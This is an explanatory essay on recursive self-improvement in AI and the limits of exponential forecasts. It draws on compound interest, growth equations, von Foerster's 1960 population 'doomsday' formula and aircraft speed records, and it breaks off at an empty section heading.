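# Compound growth in self-improving systems and the limits of exponential forecasts

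## Why self-improvement is compared to compound interest

With compound interest, a bank pays interest on earlier interest as well as on the original deposit. A saver who deposits 100 at 10 per cent a year has 110 after one year. The bank then pays 11 in the second year, which is 10 per cent of 110, and 12.10 in the third. After ten years the account holds 259. If the saver had withdrawn the 10 of interest each year, the deposit and withdrawals would total 200, so 59 of the 259 is interest on interest.

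Writers on artificial intelligence have applied the same reasoning to machines since the 1960s. Designing a better machine takes skill, and a better machine may have more of that skill, so each machine could help to design a better one, much as each year's interest enlarges the sum that earns interest the year after. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies the term even when humans still do almost all of the work or the gains soon fizzle out.

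People use the comparison to make forecasts. If AI capability grows the way savings do, anyone can take the growth rate of the last few years and calculate the level ten years from now. The more closely a self-improving system resembles a bank account, the more reliable that forecast is.

### Good, Yudkowsky and the return on reinvested thought

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, and expected such machines to design all later machines. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord quotes the passage and spells out what Good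 left implicit, that the process repeats, with one AI creating a second, the second creating a third, and so on.

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he did not say how much better the second machine would be than the first or how long it would take to build. A machine might design a successor 10 per cent better than itself, which then designs one 1 per cent better again, with each later improvement a tenth the size of the one before. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as Good's premises require, but none is ever much more than 11 per cent better than the first.

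In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a friend who earns 100,000 dollars a year and spends all of it. After a lecture on compound interest, the friend buys one 10,000-dollar bond that pays 500 dollars a year, and spends the 500 too. The friend proudly points out that earnings have now fed back into earning power, but cumulative earnings still grow in a straight line, by 100,500 dollars a year instead of 100,000. For exponential growth, the friend has to keep reinvesting the interest. With 100,000 dollars in bonds at 5 per cent, and four-fifths of the interest reinvested each year, the sum grows by 4 per cent a year.

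The essay also contains a test that applies to other systems, which is whether an unexpected 10,000 dollars would raise the friend's later income. Someone who buys 100 dollars of bonds every year regardless will earn no more in the long run than before. Someone who invests half of any money they find will earn more from then on, which indicates strong feedback. In the comments under the essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that in some loops each factor encourages the next, yet growth does not accelerate. Yudkowsky agreed that a loop alone is little evidence of acceleration, since feeding a process back into itself can even slow it down when returns diminish.

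The argument therefore depends on the size of the return, which Yudkowsky (2013) examined in a longer paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, as "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI uses its thinking to develop faster computers or better algorithms, and the open question is how much additional thinking those then provide. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that split a uranium atom released more neutrons, some of which split further atoms, so the outcome depended on how many new neutrons each neutron led to on average. While that number was below one, the neutron level rose a little and flattened out. At 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until the shutdown 28 minutes later, increasing about 16,000-fold over 14 doublings.

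If an AI's return is well below one, its self-improvement would fizzle out. For example, if 1,000 units of work yield a gain equal to the natural logarithm of 1,000, the gain is about 6.91. Reinvesting it raises the gain to 6.915, and reinvesting again changes it by less than 0.00001. A return slightly above one would resemble the world economy, where people have long reinvested the gains from discoveries and output has grown roughly exponentially. A return far above one would produce Good's intelligence explosion. The argument for a return that high is that an AI could use its gains to give itself a larger or faster brain, which no human inventor has been able to do. This is a reason to expect a higher return than in human history, but it doesn't establish how much higher, and Yudkowsky presents the number as an open problem.

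AI companies now make a version of the argument about their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the company hands a growing share of AI development to AI systems and works faster as a result. Taken far enough, the trend points to a system that designs its own successor, which Anthropic called possible but "not inevitable". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who described the chain much as Good had and said that each version of Claude could build the next with no human involved.

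### Felten's savings account

In January 2018, Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used the example of a savings account to reply to Good in two posts on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* defines exponential growth as growth in which the increase is proportional to the size already reached. An account that earns 1 per cent a year meets this definition. It doubles in about 70 years and again in the next 70, without ever suddenly producing what Felten, in the second post, called a "wealth explosion".

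The doubling time is the natural measure of how fast such growth is, since it stays the same as the sum grows. Dividing 70 by the annual percentage rate gives a fair estimate at low rates: 70 years at 1 per cent, 23 at 3 per cent, 7 at 10 per cent. At the 60 per cent a year that Felten gives for computing power, the doubling time is 18 months. Growth at each of these rates follows the same curve, with a different scale on the time axis.

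The savings account shows that exponential growth need not be fast, but it doesn't rule out machine intelligence growing at 60 per cent a year, or 600. Felten went on to argue that fast growth in the inputs need not mean fast growth in the results people want. Felten's example was chess, where the Elo rating measures players' strength and a lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the time. The best programs' ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while the computing power and the quality of the algorithms behind them grew exponentially. If designing machines is like chess, and the speed of improvement increases only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence grows barely faster than a straight line. Felten found this plausible but did not claim to know it was true.

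Ord has since pointed out that an Elo rating is itself a logarithm, which complicates the chess example. A 100-point lead gives a 64 per cent chance of winning, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. Linear growth in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in odds. Both descriptions are correct, and nobody has shown that either scale is the proper one. A bank balance does not have this problem, because deposit and interest are in the same currency. Good's argument depends on how much a better machine adds to the design of the next, which chess ratings do not measure on either scale. Felten's example does show that the word "unquestionably" is too strong, but it gives little reason to expect slow growth.

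### The growth exponent

One equation covers most of these possibilities, and Ord describes it as the common starting point of recent work on recursive self-improvement:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the system's level, and dA/dt is how fast that level is rising, say per year. The constant k sets the general pace, and the growth exponent p (Ord writes r) determines how much the speed of improvement depends on the level. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). When p equals 1, A drops out and the percentage growth rate stays constant. As the system improves, the rate falls if p is below 1 and rises if p is above 1.

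At p = 0, the system gains the same amount every year, like the drawer. At p = 0.5, doubling the level raises the yearly gain by 41 per cent, so growth still speeds up in absolute terms, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At p = 1, doubling the level doubles the yearly gain, as in the savings account, and the doubling time stays at 0.693 divided by k. When p is above 1, doubling the level more than doubles the yearly gain, so each doubling takes less time than the last and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call this curve hyperbolic growth and the date a finite-time singularity.

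If A starts at 1 and k is 0.1, growth begins at 10 per cent a year whatever the exponent p. After t years, A equals (1 + 0.05t)² for p = 0.5, e^(0.1t) for p = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.05t)² for p = 1.5.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinity |

(The middle column reaches 2.72 in year 10, where the bank balance reached 2.59 times its starting value, because the equation adds interest at every instant and the bank adds it once a year.)

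The last row reaches infinity because each doubling takes only about 71 per cent as long as the one before. With p = 1.5, the first doubling takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9. Infinitely many such doublings fit into 20 years, just as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this; researchers who use the formula assume that something will stop the growth before it becomes infinite. Felten doubted that even milder faster-than-exponential growth was at all common. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied under the post that human population and output had grown in just this way over the long run.

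The upper rows of the table matter more to a forecaster than the last one. After two years, the lowest and highest columns differ by only 2 per cent. After five, the slow curve is 5 per cent below the exponential and the fast one 8 per cent above it. Forecasting is also harder than the table suggests, because the table fixes k in advance, while a forecaster has to estimate both k and p from the same data. Suppose the only solid measurements are 1 at the start and 1.65 in year 5. All three exponents can match both, given a suitable k. Halfway between the measurements, the slow, exponential and fast curves stand at 1.30, 1.28 and 1.26, and ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. By year 20 they have reached 4.6, 7.4 and 75, and the fast curve is less than three years from its singularity.

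Better instruments would not remove the problem entirely. The equation with a fixed exponent describes only one family of curves, and Ord shows that others lie between its cases. If the speed of improvement is proportional to A multiplied by the logarithm of A, growth outruns every exponential but never becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after would look like the approach to a singularity, but there would be none if that pattern continued. Whether a formula becomes infinite at a finite date depends on its behaviour at every level of A, however high, so past data cannot settle the matter without an assumption about the form of the curve.

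### Where the analogy fails

A bank fixes its interest rate by contract, so the rate stays the same however large the balance grows. The return on research can change, because each discovery leaves one fewer to make and people tend to make the easy ones early. The return on the next round therefore depends on what remains to be found. There may also be a ceiling beyond which nothing remains, whereas interest can accrue indefinitely. Banks also pay interest on a fixed schedule, but the time that one round of improvement takes can shrink or grow.

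Money also needs only time to earn interest. A new AI model needs chips, electricity, experiments and people who can judge the results, and most of these do not get better or more plentiful just because the last model was good. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about the training of language models, bases an objection on this. Lambert argues that recursive self-improvement needs a closed loop, gains that increase from one turn to the next, and no loss of efficiency. AI agents are already good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best human researchers have a different skill, making many ideas work together. Lambert expects the resulting friction to make progress look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. This is a practitioner's judgement about where the losses will arise, and Lambert does not quantify them.

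Such losses multiply along a loop. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, shows that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around it, an elasticity being the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Take a loop with two links. A model that is 10 per cent better raises research output by 5 per cent, an elasticity of 0.5, and the additional output makes the next model 4 per cent better, an elasticity of 0.8. The product is 0.4. On the next turn the 4 per cent brings 1.6, the 1.6 brings 0.64, and all the gains together come to about 17 per cent. Both links work, every improvement feeds another, and the growth peters out all the same. (Wu's own rough calculation is that the loops in AI research are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.)

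Feedback alone therefore does not imply exponential growth. Growth is exponential only when p = 1, meaning that a system twice as good improves exactly twice as fast. Economists call this a knife-edge case because the percentage growth rate falls over time if p is even slightly below 1 and rises if p is slightly above 1.

This makes it odd that so many things do seem to grow exponentially for decades. One reason is that values of p near 1 are hard to tell from 1. Another is that steady percentage growth can come from outside the loop. A saver whose account pays no interest can still produce a smooth exponential balance by raising the yearly deposit by a constant percentage. The bank statement looks much like one with compound interest until the saver's salary stops rising. Ord describes a well-known model of this kind by the economist Charles Jones, in which new ideas become harder to find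 and technology grows exponentially only because the population does.

### Why forecasters use it anyway

Exponential forecasts remain in use despite these objections because they are easy to make and often right for a while. A forecaster needs only the present level and the doubling time, and can draw the result as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Many processes also start out close to exponential before they flatten. Ord sees nothing wrong with a model that holds over a limited range. However, an exponential model gives no indication of where its range ends.

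The comparison also needs no theory of what causes the growth, which some people consider its main merit. Yudkowsky presents the dispute as a dialogue about computer chips. One speaker trusts the count of transistors per chip, which anyone can check, and dismisses "knowledge" and "difficulty" as invented quantities that nobody has measured. Some psychological evidence supports this speaker. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture the trip in detail. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo named the more accurate method the outside view. The other speaker answers that the record describes human engineers working at human speed, and that it would be strange to expect engineers who thought a million times faster to still need 18 months for the next generation of chips. Economists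 call this objection the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that a regularity observed under one set of conditions may not hold when the conditions change.

Extrapolating a trend usually predicts better than theory does while the causes of the trend stay the same. But recursive self-improvement changes one of those causes, because it alters who does the research and how fast. The long, smooth record of past growth is therefore weaker evidence about the effects of recursive self-improvement than it appears.

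Counting historical precedents does not fix this problem. Yudkowsky lists about a dozen growth records, from chess ratings to hominid brains to world output, and finds straight lines, exponentials and sudden jumps, with no common rule. AI's growth curve will not be a random draw from these records, so the most common shape is not necessarily the best forecast. Most of the records were fairly regular, which suggests that each curve reflected the particular mechanism behind it.

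A past case is therefore useful to a forecaster to the extent that someone can explain it. The explanation should state what grew, in what unit, and whether the growth came from its own earlier gains or from more people and money from outside. It should also state whether the curve that fitted the record had a falling, constant or rising percentage rate, how long the fit lasted, and what had changed when it ended. The length of the fit should be given in doublings as well as years, because 70 years is a single doubling at 1 per cent and more than forty at 60 per cent.

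## World population and the 1960 forecast of infinity

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They calculated that the world's population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two millennia. They applied the equation with a growth exponent above 1 to people instead of machines. In their model, more people improve living conditions, which allows more people to live.

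### The formula

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets denser. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so their numbers follow a logistic curve up to a ceiling. Von Foerster and his two colleagues argued that the opposite may hold for creatures that can communicate. People can pool what they know and act almost as a single player against nature, and a larger coalition may be better at producing food and warding off dangers. Von Foerster's group therefore assumed that "productivity", their word for the birth rate minus the death rate, rises with the number of people.

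To find out how steeply it rises, they collected estimates of world population from the literature. They discarded those that seemed to copy one another and kept 24, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the year. This corresponds to a growth exponent p of 2.01, so doubling the population slightly more than doubles its percentage growth rate. Each doubling takes about half of the time remaining until 2026.87. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the resulting schedule: a doubling about every 30 years in 1960, every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

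The 24 estimates typically lay about 7 per cent from the curve, and the forecast date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, or a range from 2021 to 2032. The date, 2026.87, falls in the middle of November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist whom Gibbs (2026) interviewed for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, called the exact day a joke. The margin of error measures only the scatter of the estimates around the curve, so it doesn't account for the possibility that population growth will depart from the curve.

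"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" treats this as a small assumption. It says that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years, and that its own forecast extrapolates only 4 per cent beyond the last data point. But the 4 per cent is a share of calendar years, 68 out of 1,958. The formula gives about five population doublings between the year 0 and 1960, and infinitely many between then and the forecast date.

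None of the three expected an infinite number of people. The paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population constant, which would require cutting the birth rate to about half, or a little over two children per family. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who had meant it as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to limit population growth before finite resources did. Rocha was responding to *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*, a 2026 retrospective in *Science* by the economist Javier Birchenall. By Rocha's account, Birchenall credits the paper's modelling and early successes and describes its eventual failure, but overlooks that it was meant humorously.

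### How long the forecast held

The table compares the formula with later United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

For more than 30 years the formula's predictions were, if anything, too low. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby called a 1987 follow-up "Still Ahead of Schedule", according to Umpleby's list *Papers on World Population*. The mathematician Brad Willms made the same observation about 1994, halfway to doomsday, in the talk *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. The population was then a little under twice its 1960 level, so the forecast held for nearly one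 doubling after publication.

However, the growth rate had diverged from the formula much earlier. It peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year, when the formula implied only about 1.6, and then fell while the formula's rate kept rising. The two rates crossed in the mid-1970s. By 1990 the formula implied 2.7 per cent, but the population was growing by about 1.8. The population stayed above the curve until the 1990s only because of the lead it had built up during the years of faster growth. The forecast's failure was therefore visible in the growth rates at least a decade before it appeared in the totals.

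### The demographic transition

The acceleration ended because people had fewer children, not because of famine or a lack of space. Demographers call this change the demographic transition, which the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* describes as "the historic shift towards longer lives and smaller families". Death rates usually fall some decades before birth rates, and the population grows fast in between. Much of the world was at this stage in 1960, when medicine, sanitation and better food supplies had cut death rates but birth rates were still high.

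Birth rates then fell too. Average births per woman fell from 3.3 in 1990 to 2.3 in the UN's 2024 figures, summarised in IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, and Shendruk puts the global birth rate at roughly half its 1960 level. That is about the cut the 1960 paper had called for. Cohen's criticism in Gibbs, that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children", is true of the formula. The paper did discuss smaller families, but as something a society would have to bring about through laws or taxes, and with extraordinary difficulty. Some governments did use force, most notably China's, but in most countries couples made the change themselves.

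In von Foerster's loop, more people led to better living conditions, which led to more surviving children. The first link held after 1960, since incomes and harvests continued to rise, but the second reversed because richer parents wanted smaller families. The formula combined both links into one exponent, so it could fit the past closely without accounting for why people have children.

Evidence of the reversal existed before 1960. French families had begun to shrink in the late eighteenth century and British ones in the nineteenth, as those countries grew richer. Von Foerster and his colleagues used world totals to reduce the effect of migration and local fluctuations, but those totals also hid the countries where the loop had already weakened.

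Economists still disagree about why richer parents want fewer children. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (Kearney and Levine, 2025) attributes the recent decline less to particular costs or policies than to "shifting priorities", meaning that parenthood has become less central to adult life. *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) puts more weight on costs, arguing that modern life makes it cheap to have no children and expensive to have a third. Nobody in 1960 had a model that would have predicted the timing of the decline.

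On 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people, according to DeGeurin (2026) in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. Demographers now disagree about when the population will start to fall. The United Nations, in *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056. They estimate that births may already have fallen below the replacement level, the number needed for each generation to replace the last.

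### Kremer's model of people and ideas

The 1960 paper assumed that more people meant better living conditions but did not explain how. The economist Michael Kremer provided a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Output in Kremer's model depends on technology, labour and a fixed amount of land, so adding people lowers output per head. Population then adjusts until income per head returns to subsistence, as Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798. Each person also has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use every invention. The percentage growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population.

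If land accounts for a third of output, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people before income falls back to subsistence, so population grows three times as fast as technology. Technology's growth rate is proportional to population, so doubling the population also doubles its percentage growth rate. This is the growth equation with p = 2, and von Foerster's group had found almost exactly that value by fitting a curve. In Kremer's data, which begin a million years ago, each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, close to the 0.53 or so implied by the 1960 formula. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both studies drew on much the same history.

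Kremer's other test compared separate regions, so it did not need a long population record. About 12,000 years ago, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. If ideas come from people, the region that started with the most land and people should have advanced furthest by about 1500, when European ships began to reconnect them. By then Eurasia and Africa had about 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. Tasmanians had simpler tools than Australians, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This order fits the model, but five regions is a small sample, and the biggest also had the best plants and animals to domesticate. The geographer Jared Diamond has argued that this advantage explains much of Eurasia's lead.

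The model also allows for the break in the twentieth century. Population growth has a limit because women can have only so many children. When technology improves too fast for population growth to keep up, income rises above subsistence. If people with higher incomes then choose smaller families, population growth slows while technology continues to advance.

### One accelerating curve or several phases

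David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, extended this line of work from population to the world economy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). A plague or a war reduces population and output, which affects later growth, but the 1960 fit had treated every departure from the curve as noise with no effect on the future. Roodman therefore modelled world output since 10,000 BC as a growth process with random shocks whose effects carry forward. He estimated the exponent from the data at a little over 1.5.

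In the fitted model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman noted that this contradicts the laws of physics and is hard to reconcile with two centuries of steady growth in income per person in the leading economies. When he added exhaustible natural resources to the model, output collapsed instead of growing to infinity. He concluded that the human system looks unstable, which is a weaker claim than saying growth will speed up.

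Robin Hanson had earlier fitted much the same history with a series of exponentials instead of a hyperbola. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), world output grows exponentially for a long time, then at a much higher exponential rate once a new way of living takes over. Output doubled roughly every 220,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every 6 years in the industrial economy. Hanson also forecast that, if the pattern continues, another phase could begin within a century, with a doubling time measured in days, but he called the evidence for this weak.

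The two accounts can agree about the past but differ about the next few decades. On Roodman's curve, growth should already be speeding up. In Hanson's scheme, growth stays at the industrial rate until something new takes over, and two earlier transitions are too few to predict when that would happen.

Better statistical methods might not settle the matter, because the ancient figures are so poor. Nobody counted the world's people in 1000 BC, so scholars multiply a plausible density by the inhabited area, or draw a smooth line between two dates for which they have some evidence. For ancient output, they often multiply the population figure by an assumed subsistence income, so the output series adds little information to the population series. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane made this objection in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand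 Years* (2023). Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that such data cannot show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps.

A rough calculation shows the scale of the problem. Between 1000 BC and AD 1000, the 1960 formula has the population growing 2.9-fold. A steady doubling every 900 years, as in Hanson's farming phase, gives a factor of 4.7. If both curves pass through the same population in AD 1000, they differ by a factor of 1.6 two thousand years earlier. Modern estimates for the year 1, a much better documented date, range from about 170 million to more than 300 million, which is a wider gap. (The 1960 formula gives 95 million for that period, so its 7 per cent accuracy applied only to the estimates its authors had found.)

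Smooth population estimates also make smooth models fit better. Most of Roodman's data points fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions from earlier points. If the model's random shocks were the right size, only about a fifth would fall there. One likely reason is that the people who compiled the ancient figures smoothed away many of the plagues and collapses.

*Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) describes world population over the past 12,000 years as a series of regimes, some faster than exponential, some slower and some flat. The latest change, to slower growth, came around 1970. One equation produces all of these regimes, but only if its main parameter takes a new value in each, and the equation does not determine when that value will change. The paper's scenario in which world population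 halves by 2064 also assumes that the Earth can sustain only 2 billion people and that this limit takes effect at once.

The evidence does indicate that population grew far faster in 1960 than in 1500, and faster in 1500 than in the Stone Age. Every model here is consistent with that. But the exact exponent, and therefore any date for a singularity, depends on population estimates for the centuries historians know least about.

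### Whether machines could close the loop again

In a 2019 essay, the writer Scott Alexander linked the end of accelerating population growth to a change in the world economy, whose doubling time had shrunk along with the population's for thousands of years and stopped shrinking around 1960. His explanation, which draws on conversations with Paul Christiano, follows Kremer's loop. As long as most people lived near subsistence, extra wealth fed extra people, and some of those people invented things. After the demographic transition, extra wealth went into higher incomes and more machines. A tractor can replace many farm workers but cannot invent anything, so the economy grew while the number of inventors no longer increased at the old accelerating rate.

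Alexander suggested that AI could restore the link between money and the number of researchers. If machines can do research, money can again buy more researchers, their discoveries bring in more money, and the growth rate can resume rising. The machines would not have to be much more intelligent than people. Human births would not limit their number, since a company can copy a program in far less time than it takes to raise a child. Alexander called the argument very speculative and expected some other bottleneck to appear eventually.

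The weak point is the assumption that the number of researchers limited growth. Even after population growth slowed, the number of scientists and engineers rose much faster than the population, as universities trained a larger share of each generation. Yet income per person in the richest countries did not accelerate. The likely reason, which Alexander acknowledged, is that people make the easier discoveries first. In Kremer's basic model, by contrast, a given number of people always produces the same percentage improvement, however much they already know. If returns diminish, machine researchers would bring back accelerating growth only if their number and skill increased faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

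## Aircraft speed and the S-curve

Aircraft speeds rose steeply for half a century and then stopped rising. The data are much better than those for ancient populations because the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale, the governing body for air sports, has certified record flights since the early days of flying. The table lists a selection of these records, excluding rocket planes.

| Year | Record (km/h) | Aircraft | Growth per year since the row above |
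|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 77 | Blériot XI | |
| 1913 | 204 | Deperdussin Monocoque | 27% |
| 1923 | 429 | Curtiss R2C-1 | 7.7% |
| 1934 | 709 | Macchi M.C.72 | 4.7% |
| 1939 | 755 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | 1.4% |
| 1945 | 976 | Gloster Meteor (jet) | 4.0% |
| 1955 | 1,323 | F-100C Super Sabre | 3.2% |
| 1965 | 3,332 | Lockheed YF-12A | 10% |
| 1976 | 3,530 | Lockheed SR-71 | 0.5% |

Steady growth of 5.6 per cent a year, or a doubling every 13 years, matches the aircraft speed record to within 40 per cent from 1913 to 1965, a period of four doublings. The record rose by only 6 per cent over the next 11 years, and nobody has beaten the SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, in the 50 years since. If the earlier trend had continued, the record would now be above 90,000 km/h, more than twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

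Aircraft speed grew unevenly. Propeller aircraft had almost stopped getting faster by the late 1930s, and then jets took over. The decade to 1965 had the fastest growth since before the First World War, so anyone who judged by recent progress would have been most optimistic just before the growth ended.

A fast aeroplane does little to help engineers design a faster one, so growth in aircraft speed hardly compounded. It came mostly from outside, through better engines and fuels and the money governments spent on them during two world wars and the Cold War.

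### Forecasts from the steep part of the curve

In 1961, the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine published an essay called "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative". In an excerpt reprinted as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, Stine describes a curve of top speeds that members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew in 1953 to persuade people that space flight was close. By his account, the curve reached orbital speed in late 1957 and escape velocity shortly after. Sputnik reached orbit in October 1957. Stine gave this account after Sputnik's launch, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast published in 1953 would be.

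Experts who ignored such curves could be far too cautious. According to the introduction to Stine's article, I. M. Levitt, a planetarium director, predicted shortly after Sputnik that people would travel to the Moon in about 2000, but they landed there in 1969.

Stine's own curve began with a man walking in 30,000 BC and continued through horses, ships, trains and aircraft to rockets. It bent upwards even on a logarithmic chart, which means it rose faster than exponentially. Stine extended it to the date when it became vertical and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", though he had no idea how. Other curves in the essay implied that by 1981 each person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that anyone born after 2000 would have an unlimited lifespan.

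The writer Damien Broderick (1997), in the mailing-list post *STINE*, objected that such curves merely joined "four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". The top speed of a horse can't be used to predict that of a rocket. Stine had noticed that the speed of each kind of vehicle levelled off, but he trusted that a faster kind would always follow. When Broderick asked him about the predictions decades later, Stine replied only that science fiction was "STILL too conservative", according to Broderick's earlier post *Re: PREDICTION* (1996).

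More sober people also expected speeds to keep rising. In *Conservatives* (1967), a passage from a National Academy of Sciences study, the aeronautical engineer Francis Clauser chided engineers for always imagining a natural barrier that would flatten the curve. In October of that year the X-15, a rocket plane released from a bomber in flight, reached 7,274 km/h. No crewed aircraft has flown faster under its own power. Broderick notes that in 1973 the futurist F. M. Esfandiary still expected that by the late 1980s passenger planes could reach any place on Earth in under 40 minutes.

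### What stopped the rise

Air resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, and the power needed to overcome it grows with the cube. At a given height, flying twice as fast takes about eight times the power, and shock waves add further drag near the speed of sound. Aircraft can avoid some of this drag by flying higher, in thinner air, but they still heat up. Air at high altitude is about −56 °C, but air compressed at the nose reaches about 117 °C at twice the speed of sound and more than 400 °C at the SR-71's record speed. Ordinary aluminium alloys lose strength well below 400 °C, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly from titanium.

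Higher speeds were still possible. NASA's X-43A, an uncrewed test vehicle with an air-breathing engine, reached 10,870 km/h in 2004, three times the SR-71's record. But its engine ran for only about ten seconds, and nobody has paid to turn it into an aircraft that carries people.

Concorde shows why airliner speeds levelled off. It flew passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. Its sonic boom was so loud that the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which ruled out many of the best routes. Only British Airways and Air France bought it. Each further gain in speed was also worth less to travellers. A 6,000 km journey takes six hours at 1,000 km/h, three at 2,000 and one and a half at 4,000, so the second doubling saves half as much time as the first and costs far more.

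Air forces also lost interest in higher speeds, because missiles could shoot down fast, high-flying aircraft and satellites took over much of their reconnaissance. The American F-35 fighter, in service since 2015, has a lower top speed than the F-104 that set the speed record in 1958.

Aircraft speeds levelled off when customers stopped paying for faster planes, some way below the speeds engineers could have reached. That limit depended on fuel prices, noise rules and military strategy as well as physics, and a chart of past speeds contains no information about these factors.

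### The logistic curve and its ceiling

Growth that starts out nearly exponential and flattens towards a ceiling usually gets the name S-curve. The simplest version is the logistic curve. The physicist Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, describes the rule behind it: the speed of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth that remains. In the notation used so far,

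dA/dt = kA(1 − A/M)

where M is the ceiling. Without the bracket, this is the exponential equation. While A is small compared with M, the bracket is close to 1 and hardly matters. At half the ceiling, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half its original value, and at the ceiling it is zero. If A starts at 1, the solution is

A(t) = M / (1 + (M − 1)e^(−kt))

The table compares an exponential with two logistic curves that also start at 1 and have a k of 10 per cent.

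| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| 40 | 55 | 52 | 36 |
| 60 | 403 | 288 | 80 |
| 80 | 2,981 | 749 | 97 |

In year 20, a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the level by about 6 per cent. To estimate the ceiling at that stage, a forecaster has to detect a very slight slowdown in growth. When a process has reached 5 per cent of its ceiling, its growth rate has dropped from 10 per cent a year to 9.5. The growth rate of the aircraft record varied between 1 and 27 per cent, which would hide such a small change.

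Modis calculates that an S-curve has fallen visibly behind its initial exponential, by 15 per cent, when it reaches about 13 per cent of its ceiling. The difference can take longer to appear in practice because forecasters fit the exponential to the same data. In Modis's example of total American oil production since 1859, an exponential fitted the data as well as a logistic curve until 1951, when the total had reached about 20 per cent of the ceiling that Modis later estimated.

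### How well fitted S-curves forecast

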